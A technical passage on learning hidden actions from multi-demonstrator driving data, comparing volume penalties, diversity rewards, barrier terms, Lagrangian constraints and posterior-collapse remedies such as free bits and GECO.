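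When p is close enough to 1, a second theorem gives an error proportional to δ instead of √δ, plus a term proportional to p − 1. However, if there are pure demonstrators, other algorithms can search for them among the columns of P. The best of these has a guarantee stronger by a factor of k^(3/2) than that of minimum volume, and it runs in polynomial time, whereas finding the minimum-volume simplex is NP-hard in general.

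Barbarino and colleagues also give an explicit condition under which the components stay linearly independent:

δ < σ_min q / (2p √(k(k − 1))).

If X and Y really have pure policies, σ_min is 0.2 and the limit is 0.071. This limit is exact because noise of 0.071 can move each driver's estimated distribution halfway to 50/50, and the allowed error of 0.071 covers the other half. A collapsed model then becomes acceptable and has the smallest volume. With about 400 transitions per driver, the sampling error for a given driver stays below 0.071 roughly 95% of the time.

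Li and colleagues study how many points are needed to estimate the simplex accurately. In their model, each point corresponds to one demonstrator with a random policy. For k actions, the number of demonstrators needed grows roughly as k²/α², where α is the target total-variation distance between uniform distributions on the true and estimated simplices. Their guarantee applies only with very many demonstrators, on the order of 10¹¹ for eight actions.

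Their guarantee also holds only if the noise is at most a constant times α²/(k − 1), so the accuracy it provides is again limited by the square root of the noise. Adding demonstrators does not lower this limit. For a driving data set, this is a reason to record more transitions from each driver at comparable observations, as well as recruiting more drivers.

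## Keeping policies and components distinct

Because a volume penalty can make components collapse, a natural response is to add a term that keeps either the components or the policies apart. For drivers X and Y, whose data fit any model with st = 0.05, these two choices lead to opposite answers.

The table lists common rewards of both kinds. For the highest-scoring symmetric exact fit, the last column shows how much switching actions changes the chance of a widening gap.

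| Kept apart | Reward | Formula | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Pairwise divergence | Σ_{a<b} D(pₐ, p_b) | 100 |
| Components | Orthogonality | −Σ_{a<b} (tₐᵀt_b)² | 100 |
| Components | Determinantal prior | log det(TᵀT) | 100 |
| Components | Repulsive prior | −c Σ_{a<b} 1/d_ab² | 100 |
| Policies | Mutual information | Σₑ wₑ KL(πₑ ‖ π̄) | 20 |
| Policies | Log-determinant | log det(ΠΠᵀ) | 20 |

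Here D is a symmetric divergence between two components, tₐ is column a of T, d_ab is the distance between components a and b, and c sets the strength of the prior. π̄ is the average policy, weighted by each driver's share wₑ of the data.

Rewarding both log-determinants with equal weights doesn't favor any exact fit for X and Y over another. The product of det(TᵀT) and det(ΠΠᵀ) is 0.04 in every exact fit, so the two log-determinants have the same sum everywhere on the curve.

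A sum of pairwise divergences can be large even when two of three components coincide, as long as the third is far away. The determinantal and repulsive priors rule this out, because their logarithms go to minus infinity when any two components coincide. Requiring orthogonality is too strict, because two probability vectors are orthogonal only if no outcome is possible under both, and in the first driving example either action can lead to any of the three outcomes.

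Mutual information between driver and action can be high even when a component is idle, because two actions are enough to tell two groups of drivers apart. But the determinant of ΠΠᵀ is zero when a component is idle. The data also set a minimum for the mutual information. The driver affects the outcome only through the action, so the action must carry at least as much information about the driver as the outcome does. For X and Y, this minimum is 0.020 nats in any exact fit.

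### Higher scores without more separation

*Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE* (2026) analyses a log-determinant reward for experts that are small low-rank additions to a pretrained network. Multiplying an expert's matrix by ever larger numbers raises the reward without limit, even if some of the matrix's singular values are zero, so the reward needs a separate limit on scale.

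Components of a transition model can't grow like this, since their probabilities sum to one, but their variances can shrink. In the earlier example of braking and accelerating, with a kernel width of 1 metre, the determinant of the similarity matrix G was 0.32. Cutting both standard deviations from 0.5 to 0.05 metres raises it to 0.63 without any change in the means. A reward for distinct components therefore also favours the small variances that a variance floor is meant to prevent.

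With continuous latent actions, the counterpart of T is the decoder's Jacobian J, whose columns show how the prediction changes with each latent number. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) maximises log det(JᵀJ) for an autoencoder that reconstructs its data exactly, and proves an identifiability result assuming the latent numbers influence the data in diverse enough ways. Scale matters here too, because halving every latent number and doubling J to compensate raises log det(JᵀJ) without changing the reconstruction.

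*METATRON* (2026), a controller for humanoid robots, sets a target for the difference instead of rewarding ever larger ones. In one of its versions, training draws two random latent vectors z₁ and z₂ of length one, decodes both in the same situation and adds the loss

10⁻⁴ E[(1 − D₁₂ / (½(1 − z₁ᵀz₂) + 10⁻⁵))²],

where D₁₂ is the mean squared difference between the two decoded actions. The loss is zero when that difference matches the distance between the latents. A transition model could apply the same formula to predicted outcomes, but the target would be the same in every situation, even in a parked car, where braking and coasting do the same thing.

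### Schur's barrier and the full objective

Schur adds a term for the policies only:

B = (1/n) Σᵢ [τ − log det(Π(oᵢ)Π(oᵢ)ᵀ + εI)]₊.

The brackets [x]₊ stand for x when x is positive and for zero otherwise. Once the log-determinant exceeds the threshold τ, the term has no further effect. The full objective is

L + λ_vol R + λ_pol B + λ_lab A, with A = −(1/r) Σⱼ log π(aⱼ*|oⱼ,eⱼ).

L is the average negative log-likelihood and R is the volume penalty. The term A uses r examples with recorded actions aⱼ* to fix the names of the actions, and is optional if the names don't matter.

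Schur uses a barrier because the theory treats diverse policies as a condition that the true model meets, which doesn't imply that more diversity is better. A reward would keep increasing diversity after the condition holds. Suppose the two components are already known, with s = 0.25, and the true policies of X and Y put 70% and 30% on action 1. A reward of 0.01 × log det(ΠΠᵀ) moves them to about 77% and 23%, which lowers the likelihood. A barrier doesn't change them if τ is below about −1.8, the logarithm of the true determinant of 0.16.

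Besides fixing which name goes with which component, the labels can expose wrong policies. If the true rates are 70% and 30%, the minimum-volume fit wrongly gives both drivers pure policies. Ten labelled actions from each driver in comparable situations would contradict this fit with 99.9% probability, since one action that a pure policy rules out is enough. However, A trains only the policies. If the labelled examples also include the next observation, adding −log p(o′|o,a*) to the loss trains the components directly. With s = 0.25, collapsing the components then raises the loss by 0.131 nats per labelled transition, compared with 0.020 per unlabelled one.

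### What the barrier can and cannot prevent

The barrier prevents the policies from collapsing, but only the fit term L prevents the components from collapsing. If all the components are identical, each driver's forecast is that one component, whatever the driver's policy. The policies can then spread out without lowering the likelihood until the barrier is zero. For X and Y, the fully collapsed model with pure policies has a barrier of zero, so it still beats the exact fit once λ_vol exceeds 0.005 (with ε at 0.001), the same threshold as without the barrier.

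The barrier is more useful early in training. When λ_vol and ε are both 0.001, small differences near s = t = 0 take about 2,900 gradient steps to grow tenfold without the barrier. A barrier with λ_pol = 0.001 drives the policies apart and cuts this to about 29 steps. By the time t reaches 0.2, the likelihood pulls the components apart more strongly than the volume penalty pulls them together. With many drivers, though, the barrier may first separate drivers who behave alike, because its gradient depends only on the current policies, not on the data.

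Computing B requires a policy for every driver at every frame, including drivers who were never there. Suppose drivers A and B both brake half the time on motorways, and driver C never uses motorways. The model can satisfy the barrier by assigning C a policy of always braking there. The determinant is then 0.5, even though the two drivers with motorway data have identical policies.

Choosing τ is also difficult. With two actions, Schur's theorem requires that each action have a driver who always takes it. This makes det(ΠΠᵀ) at least 1, which suggests τ = 0. Drivers A, B and C, with a determinant of 0.74, correctly fail this test. But if the data contain two drivers of each kind, the determinant quadruples to 2.96 and passes, even though the policies are no purer. Dividing ΠΠᵀ by the number of drivers would remove this effect.

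With three actions, the barrier can penalise the true model but not a false one. In the earlier example of six drivers who each mix two actions 60/40, the true policies have a determinant of 0.63, while false policies that mix the same actions 75/25 have a determinant of 1.53. Any τ between the logarithms of these numbers penalises only the true model.

Policies that differ only in how often they take a rare action can look collapsed. If one driver brakes 1% of the time and another 3%, det(ΠΠᵀ) is 0.0004. With ε = 0.001, the log-determinant is then only about 0.2 nats higher than for identical drivers.

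Schur reports no experiment with this objective, and no one seems to have published a test of it since. The nearest evidence comes from matrix factorisation and crowdsourcing, where researchers have tried rewarding distinct weights.

### Maximising the volume of the policies

Among exact fits, the largest det(ΠΠᵀ) belongs to the model with the smallest det(TᵀT), because their product is constant. Maximum-volume factorisation therefore recovers the truth under the same scattering condition as minimum volume. For noisy data, Vu Thanh and Gillis minimise

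½‖P − TΠ‖² − λ log det(ΠΠᵀ + δI),

where δ is a small constant like ε. If δ is zero, any Π without full rank makes the objective infinite, so the weight matrix can't collapse, whatever the noise.

For X and Y, the exact fit with pure policies already has the largest possible determinant, 1, so no value of λ worsens the forecasts. Minimum volume, by contrast, removes nearly all of the 20-point difference at λ = 0.01.

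When there are more drivers than actions, a large λ causes damage. Vu Thanh and Gillis prove that as λ grows, Π approaches a hard clustering into groups of equal size, if the number of columns allows it. The entries of ΠΠᵀ are nonnegative and add up to the number of drivers m, so its diagonal entries add up to at most m. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant is at most the product of the diagonal entries, which is at most (m/k)ᵏ. The determinant reaches this bound only if every driver sticks to one action and every action has m/k drivers.

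Suppose drivers A, B and C contribute equal amounts of data, and the mixture likelihood replaces the squared error. In the best exact fit, A always brakes, C never brakes and B brakes 43% of the time, which gives a determinant of 1.51. If B never brakes either, the determinant rises to 2 and the loss rises by 0.014 nats per transition. This model scores better than the exact fit when λ is above about 0.05, but it gives B and C the same forecasts. Its estimated effect of braking is 33 points, compared with 42 in the exact fit and a true effect of 60.

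In the hyperspectral image Samson, increasing λ gradually sharpened the map of each material until λ = 50 produced a hard clustering. This removed some of the false detections of water, and those that remained were pixels in shadow. Because each pixel's proportions had to sum to one, the model could represent a dark pixel only by assigning it to a dark material.

### The normalised variant

Vu Thanh and Gillis also propose scaling each row of Π to length one before computing the determinant. Suppose one driver in ten always brakes and the other nine never do. The ordinary determinant is 9, and it would be 25 if the model moved four more drivers to braking. The normalised determinant is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favour equal groups. It also gives more weight to differences in rare actions: for the drivers who brake 1% and 3% of the time, it is 0.21 instead of 0.0004.

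This variant drops the requirement that each column of Π sum to one, so it can represent shadows as weaker light. Nobody knows whether the variant is identifiable.

Vu Thanh and Gillis compared the three methods on mixtures of five known spectra, with 20 data sets for each combination of conditions. They scored each method by its worst-estimated spectrum. When the proportions summed to one, ordinary maximum volume did best and the normalised variant came second. When simulated lighting differences meant the proportions no longer summed to one, the normalised variant did better than minimum volume. Policies always sum to one, so these results favour ordinary maximum volume for drivers, provided the actions are about equally common.

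On the real images Moffett and Samson, the normalised variant separated water, soil and trees clearly better than the other two methods. Jasper, an image with four materials, was harder. Separating water from road required a larger λ, but that would also have assigned pixels that mix trees and soil to one or the other. Adding a fifth component to represent that mixture solved the problem. For a planner, such a component would be a false action because it blends two real ones.

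The normalised variant also treats surplus components differently from minimum volume, which can shrink them to zero. With six components for Samson, the normalised variant found three kinds of tree and two kinds of soil. Vu Thanh and Gillis then added up the varieties of each material, and the resulting map of water was cleaner than the one from three components. In a driving model, someone would likewise have to decide which components are varieties of the same action.

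### Evidence from crowdsourced labels

Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels*, combined a mixture likelihood with a volume term three years before Schur. Their data are images that several unreliable annotators have labelled, and the goal is to train a classifier without knowing the true labels. The probability that annotator m gives image x the label j is

Σ_c A_m(j,c) f_c(x),

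where f_c(x) is the classifier's probability for true class c and the confusion matrix A_m shows how often annotator m gives each label to each class. The hidden class takes the place of the hidden action. Each image corresponds to a driver, with its own weights f(x), and the confusion matrices supply the components.

Let F be the matrix with one column of weights per image, and let W be the confusion matrices stacked vertically. F corresponds to Π and W to T. Ibrahim and colleagues subtract a term from the cross-entropy loss, either λ log det(FFᵀ), which keeps the weights distinct, or λ log det(WᵀW), which keeps the components distinct.

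The paper proves that each version recovers the truth up to relabelling, under different conditions. With unlimited data, the F version works if the weights are sufficiently scattered and W has full rank, so no annotator has to be an expert. The W version works if the confusion matrices are sufficiently scattered and F has full rank. If both F and W are sufficiently scattered, the likelihood alone is enough. The paper recommends the F version when there are many images, and the W version when there are many annotators but few images.

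This is why neither kind of reward is right in general for drivers X and Y. Rewarding distinct policies gives the true answer if the drivers have pure policies, and rewarding distinct components gives it if each outcome is possible under only one action, but the data aren't enough to determine which condition holds.

The table gives average test accuracy in per cent over five runs. The annotators for MNIST (handwritten digits) were machine classifiers that each labelled about a tenth of the images. Crowdworkers labelled LabelMe (photographs of scenes) and Music (song clips).

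| Data | Annotators | Likelihood only | F version | W version | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images, some experts | 20 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 82.8 |
| MNIST, 10,000 images, no experts | 5 | 60.3 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| LabelMe | 59 | 80.4 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 79.6 |
| Music | 44 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 63.4 |

On MNIST, the likelihood alone did worse than training on the majority vote, and the F version raised accuracy by 13 and 27 points. The order of the two versions also matches the theory, although the W version's results with five annotators varied widely (standard deviation of 9 points). On Music, the improvement is smaller than the variation between runs, and another method reached 69.0%.

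The same group then dealt with images that mislead annotators in unusual ways. In *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu add an error term to each image's label probabilities, a penalty that keeps most of these errors near zero, and a volume term. The method needs several annotators to detect the outliers, because a flexible classifier can fit them if there is only one. With several, an outlier's label probabilities usually lie outside the space that the components span. In a driving model, the outlier might be a driver whose worn brakes make braking less effective. To detect such a driver this way, the model would need more possible outcomes than actions.

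*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, compares this method, COINNet, with the earlier ones on three sets of human labels:

| Data | Likelihood only | F version | W version | COINNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 87.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 92.1 |
| LabelMe | 82.8 | 87.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| ImageNet-15N | 61.4 | 80.5 | 68.8 | 93.7 |

The F version helped on two of the three data sets and made no real difference on CIFAR-10N. COINNet did best on all three, but it also handles outliers, so the comparison doesn't show how much its volume penalty contributed.

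An independent benchmark also supports the F version. *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 methods on 35 versions of five data sets, with 50 settings per method. The F version and COINNet were among the three methods that ranked consistently well however the settings were chosen, while the rankings of several others depended on that choice. Tuning with only the noisy labels worked almost as well as tuning with the true ones.

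A driving model would be harder to tune than an image classifier. Several annotators can vote on an image's true class, which gives a rough check on the classifier, but there are no such votes for a driver's actions. Held-out likelihood can't replace this check because it is the same for every model that fits exactly.

The crowdsourcing problem is easier in other ways too. Thousands of images share the same confusion matrices, whereas a transition model's components change from frame to frame, and only a few drivers may pass through each situation. Most photographs clearly belong to one class, so nearly all the weight falls on that class. Ibrahim and colleagues also start every confusion matrix at the identity, which assumes that annotators are usually right. Hidden actions have no comparable starting point, because an outcome such as a widening gap doesn't name an action.

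### Differences that the data do not contain

All these rewards can create differences that aren't real. Suppose drivers X and Y behave identically, the gap widens half the time for both, and each contributes 100 transitions. By chance, their observed rates will differ by about 6 percentage points on average. A reward for distinct policies makes each driver's policy pure, so the estimated effect of the action is those 6 points. A reward for distinct components makes each action's outcome certain, so the estimated effect is 100 points. Both models fit these data at least as well as the true one.

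Schur's volume penalty partly corrects the first error. With pure policies and both λ_vol and ε set to 0.001, it reduces a false effect of 6 points to between 2 and 3 points. But it would shrink a real effect of the same size just as much.

One way to check for invented effects is to shuffle the driver labels among transitions from comparable situations and retrain the model. Shuffling makes the drivers identical on average, so any remaining effect comes from chance, the penalties or the assumed shape of the components. If braking appears to matter as much after shuffling as before, the differences between drivers are no evidence that braking has an effect.

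## Constraints instead of penalty weights

In the volume-penalty calculations for drivers X and Y, raising the penalty weight λ from 0.0050 to 0.0055 reduced the estimated effect of an action from 13 points to 3. One can instead choose how much likelihood the model may lose, so that the weight is determined during training rather than guessed.

### Two ways to state the problem

The weighted problem is to minimise L + λR, where L is the average negative log-likelihood and R is the volume penalty. The constrained problem is to

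minimise R subject to L ≤ L* + c,

where L* is the lowest attainable loss and c is the tolerance. Schur's theorem uses the second form with c = 0, but the proposed training objective uses the first and leaves the weights to the user.

The Lagrangian links the two:

R + μ(L − L* − c), with μ ≥ 0.

For a fixed multiplier μ, minimising this over the model is the same as solving the weighted problem with λ = 1/μ. The weight sets the trade-off between likelihood and log-volume. Since the log-volume depends on the kernel width, ε and the number of actions, a weight that works for one model may not suit another. The tolerance is in nats per transition, so we can compare it directly with the 0.020 nats of log-likelihood lost under complete collapse for X and Y.

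If c is above 0.020, the fully collapsed model satisfies the constraint, and it has the smallest volume, so the constrained problem selects it. A tolerance below 0.020 still allows some shrinkage. If the true chances of a widening gap are ½ ± Δ and the model predicts ½ ± s, the extra loss is about 2(Δ − s)², while complete collapse costs I ≈ 2Δ². The model therefore keeps a share of about

1 − √(c / I)

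of the difference between the drivers. With a tolerance of 0.005 nats, a quarter of I, half of the 20-point difference remains. With 0.001 nats, about 16 points remain. Keeping 90% of the difference requires a tolerance of only 1% of I.

The weighted and constrained problems can also have different solutions. With ε at 0.001, the best solution to the weighted problem never has a difference between 3 and 11 points, whatever the value of λ, because the solution jumps across that range. A constraint with a tolerance of 0.008 nats gives a difference of about 7 points. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that in some problems no weight gives the constrained solution. In its example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. Every weight gives one of the two end points, but the constrained solution lies between them.

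A constraint on the fit doesn't make the minimum-volume model the true one, however. Schur's conditions on the policies are still necessary.

### Finding the multiplier

The simplest method alternates two steps. The first updates the multiplier,

μ ← [μ + η(L − L* − c)]₊,

where η is a step size, and the second takes a gradient step on R + μL. While the loss is above its limit, μ grows and the fit matters more. Once the loss is below the limit, μ shrinks and the volume matters more.

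An augmented Lagrangian adds a squared term that damps these movements. With g = L − L* − c and a positive constant ρ, each round minimises

R + [μ + ρg]₊² / 2ρ

over the model and then sets μ to [μ + ρg]₊. The table follows this method for X and Y from the exact fit with pure policies, with μ = 0, ρ = 100,000, ε = 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.001 nats.

| Round | Extra loss (nats) | Difference in points | New μ |
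|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0030 | 12.4 | 196 |
| 2 | 0.0014 | 14.7 | 240 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 15.2 | 258 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 15.4 | 265 |
| Limit | 0.0010 | 15.6 | 272 |

The final multiplier corresponds to λ = 0.0037, which nobody had to know in advance.

Ramirez and colleagues usually start multipliers at zero. With the simple method, this would be a mistake because training would at first minimise only the volume. The components would become near-duplicates, which likelihood training is slow to separate. It is safer to fit the model on likelihood first and then start with a large μ.

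The simple method can also oscillate without converging. For X and Y, this happens at tolerances between about 0.006 and 0.013 nats, where the constrained solution is a local maximum of the Lagrangian. A large enough ρ makes it a minimum.

Noise in the loss is a separate problem. With a tolerance of 0.001 nats and batches of 256 transitions, the measured extra loss has a standard error of about 0.003 nats, even if one compares the model with a reference predictor on the same transitions. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) updates the multipliers from a moving average that gives each new batch a weight of 1%. That would reduce the standard error to about 0.0002 nats, but the multipliers would respond more slowly to changes in the loss.

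Experiments by Ramirez and colleagues favor constraints over penalty weights, though on simpler problems than this one. Finding a penalty weight that made a network use half of its parameters took seven training runs, while a constrained method can reach that target in one. In another task, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights came within a percentage point of that target, but 15 of 20 multiplier step sizes did. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. Updating the multipliers added about 5% to the training time in the classification task and under 2% in the other.

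Earlier, however, *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reported that Lagrangian methods had done worse than simple penalties in deep convolutional networks, despite needing more computation. Vu Thanh and Gillis used an augmented Lagrangian to maximise the volume of the policies. It still worked at λ = 50, where their gradient method crashed, but its multipliers only enforce an identity between two matrices, so they still had to choose λ.

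### Measuring what the demonstrators carry

The tolerance has to be well below I, the information that the demonstrator's identity carries about the outcome. To estimate I, train one predictor that sees the driver's identity and another that doesn't, and compare them on n held-out transitions:

Î = (1/n) Σᵢ log [p̂(o′ᵢ|oᵢ,eᵢ) / p̂(o′ᵢ|oᵢ)].

Neither predictor needs hidden actions. Both should have the same architecture and training budget, because the estimate's expected value is I, minus the first predictor's excess loss, plus the second's. The estimate is too low if the first predictor overfits drivers with few recordings, and too high if the second is badly trained. Each trip should go entirely into the training set or the held-out set, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

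For X and Y, the log-ratio for a single transition has a standard deviation of 0.20 nats. With 400 independent held-out transitions, the standard error is 0.010, so an estimate of 0.020 has a one-sided 95% lower limit of only about 0.004. With 10,000 transitions, the lower limit is about 0.017. A cautious tolerance would be a few per cent of the lower limit. Frames within a trip are not independent, so it is better to calculate the standard error from trip averages.

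Checking whether a model meets the tolerance also takes a lot of data. Measuring an extra loss of 0.001 nats with a standard error of 0.0005 takes about 8,000 transitions if the model and the reference predictor are scored on the same test set, and about 250,000 each if they are scored on separate ones.

Sometimes the sampling error exceeds I. If the gap widens 51% of the time for one driver and 49% for the other, I is 0.0002 nats, and 1,000 held-out transitions give a standard error of 0.0006. The data then can't justify any positive tolerance. Setting c to zero doesn't help, because L* is just as uncertain. Recording more transitions can help, as can pooling situations where the same differences between drivers should appear. Recording some actions along with their outcomes helps more, since each labelled transition can carry far more information about the components. If none of these is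 possible, a planner should treat the action's effect in these situations as unknown.

The constraint can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose one driver has worn brakes. A predictor that sees the driver's identity can learn this, but a mixture with shared components can't, so even its best loss may be above L* + c. If it is, the multiplier keeps growing and the volume penalty loses all influence. Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating a multiplier that keeps growing as a warning sign. One fix is to take L* from the mixture's own best fit without the penalty, after comparing that fit's held-out loss with those of the two predictors. If it is close to the loss of the predictor without identity, the mixture has probably collapsed and can't serve as the reference.

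A constraint that holds on average can still fail in particular situations. If drivers differ only at junctions, and differ there as X and Y do, and junctions supply 5% of the transitions, then complete collapse at junctions lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.001 nats, which a tolerance of 0.001 nats would allow. A single multiplier, like a single λ, also favours collapse wherever drivers are similar.

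Separate constraints for junctions, motorways and car parks would help with both problems. Ramirez and colleagues cite an application with fairness constraints for 100 subgroups, so the number of multipliers need not be an obstacle. But each situation needs enough held-out data to estimate I separately.

### Limits on average responsibilities

Posterior regularisation puts constraints on the responsibilities in the E-step. Let rᵢₐ be the ordinary responsibilities. The method replaces them with the closest qᵢₐ, measured by KL(q ‖ r), whose averages stay within chosen limits. For a minimum share mₐ for each component, the solution is

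qᵢₐ = rᵢₐ exp(νₐ) / Σ_b rᵢ_b exp(ν_b),

where νₐ ≥ 0 is a multiplier that stays at zero unless component a would fall below its minimum. Fixing the averages exactly, instead of setting limits, gives Sinkhorn EM.

In the earlier example, drivers brake in 2% of steps. If the braking component's weight has fallen to 0.1% but its predictions are still correct, one ordinary EM step raises the weight only to 0.11%. With a minimum weight of 1%, one step raises it to 1%. The constraint then has no further effect, and ordinary EM continues towards 2%. If drivers braked in only 0.5% of steps, however, the minimum would force other transitions into the braking component.

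Limits on how often each driver takes an action can also narrow the choice among exact fits, which a fit tolerance can't do. Suppose a short trial with pedal sensors shows that X takes action 1 between 65% and 75% of the time, and Y between 25% and 35%. Among the symmetric exact fits, t is then between 0.15 and 0.25. Since st = 0.05, the action changes the chance of a widening gap by 40 to 67 percentage points, compared with 20 to 100 without the limits.

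The classifier with the 70% target is a close parallel, although it constrains the network's average output rather than its responsibilities. Averages over small batches are noisy. An action taken in 2% of transitions appears about five times in a batch of 256, so the limits should apply to averages over many batches.

### Minimum information in the latent

For models with an encoder, several methods try to guarantee that the latent z carries information. Free bits, from *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016), divides z into groups and replaces the KL term of the variational bound with

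Σⱼ max(λ_fb, KLⱼ),

where KLⱼ is the average KL divergence of group j over a batch. Below the floor λ_fb, using less information no longer lowers the loss. The paper uses the floor to avoid the stall already described for latent-action models, in which the encoder improves slowly while the decoder makes little use of z. In its experiments on small photographs, floors between 0.125 and 2 nats per group improved the fit.

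In the earlier example with the car ahead, a forward model with several peaks had a loss of 1.39 nats whatever z encoded. A floor of log 2, or 0.69 nats, raises the loss to 2.08 when z encodes nothing and leaves it at 1.39 in the other three cases. Collapse is no longer optimal, but encoding only the car ahead still gives the same loss as encoding the driver's action. The floor also applies to the batch average, so the model can meet it by using z at busy junctions and encoding nothing elsewhere.

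Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs*, choose the encoder and prior so that their KL divergence can't fall below a minimum δ. In their main version, the prior makes successive latents correlated, while the encoder treats them as independent. For n steps and correlations αⱼ in the different latent dimensions, the divergence is at least

½ Σⱼ [(n − 2) log(1 + αⱼ²) − log(1 − αⱼ²)].

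With one dimension, 100 steps and α = 0.5, the minimum is about 11 nats, or 0.11 per step. On the same kind of small photographs, their model matched the likelihood of a strong decoder without latents while still using z. They found that free bits was sensitive to its settings, and that z collapsed as a gradually increasing KL weight approached 1.

But a minimum KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the latent carries information about the transition. An encoder that always outputs the same code has a KL divergence of log K from a uniform prior over K codes, yet that code carries no information. The same can happen with Gaussian latents if the encoder always returns the same distribution and it differs from the prior.

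GECO, the method of Rezende and Viola, constrains the fit instead. It minimises the KL divergence subject to

E‖o′ − ô′‖² ≤ κ²,

written here for transitions, and multiplies its multiplier by the exponential of the violation so that it stays positive. They designed it for models that stored far more in z than good reconstructions required. On photographs, GECO reduced the divergence between the encoder's average output and the prior from 725 to 45.

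A strict enough limit also prevents collapse. In the car-ahead example, a forward model that predicts a single outcome has a squared error of 1.25 without z, so any lower limit forces the model to use z. Encoding only the car ahead reduces the error to 0.25, so the limit has to be below 0.25 before z must contain anything about the driver's action. Razavi and colleagues and *Learning Hierarchical Priors in VAEs* (2019) point out that GECO's final objective is not necessarily a bound on the likelihood, so one has to compute the likelihood separately before comparing it with a tolerance in nats.

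Free bits is still used for latent actions. In *Latent World Modeling for Point-Cloud Video Pretraining*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model on videos made of 3D points, using a latent action with eight dimensions and a floor of 0.2 nats on each. To check that the forecast depends on the latent action, they replaced it with one from another clip, and the error rose. The error rose more for a variant whose encoder also received the previous state, but 71% of the variation in that variant's latent was between clips rather than within them, compared with 24% in the main model. They suspect that it encoded the identity of the scene. The variant was also no better than a model without latent actions at helping a network label the steps of a task.

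*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) argues against such floors when the predictor has another good source of information, because forcing z to carry more information than is useful for prediction adds noise. In its image recognition tests, accuracy was 63.9% without a floor, 61.7% with a floor of 0.01 nats per dimension and 52.5% with a floor of 0.1. The paper instead uses a prior that learns to predict z from the context. A transition model's gate is already such a prior, but the tie in the car-ahead example still arises.

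*Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) combines a floor with a check on what z contains. It gives the encoder the same frame twice and penalises z if it is far from a reference point representing no change. This discourages z from storing the background, but z can still encode the motion of the car ahead, because the car moves between real frames.

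With demonstrator labels, training could require z to carry a minimum amount of information about the driver, given the current frame. This would exclude a latent that encodes only the car ahead, as long as that car behaves the same way for every driver. For X and Y, the minimum could be as high as 0.020 nats, because the true action always carries at least that much information about the driver.
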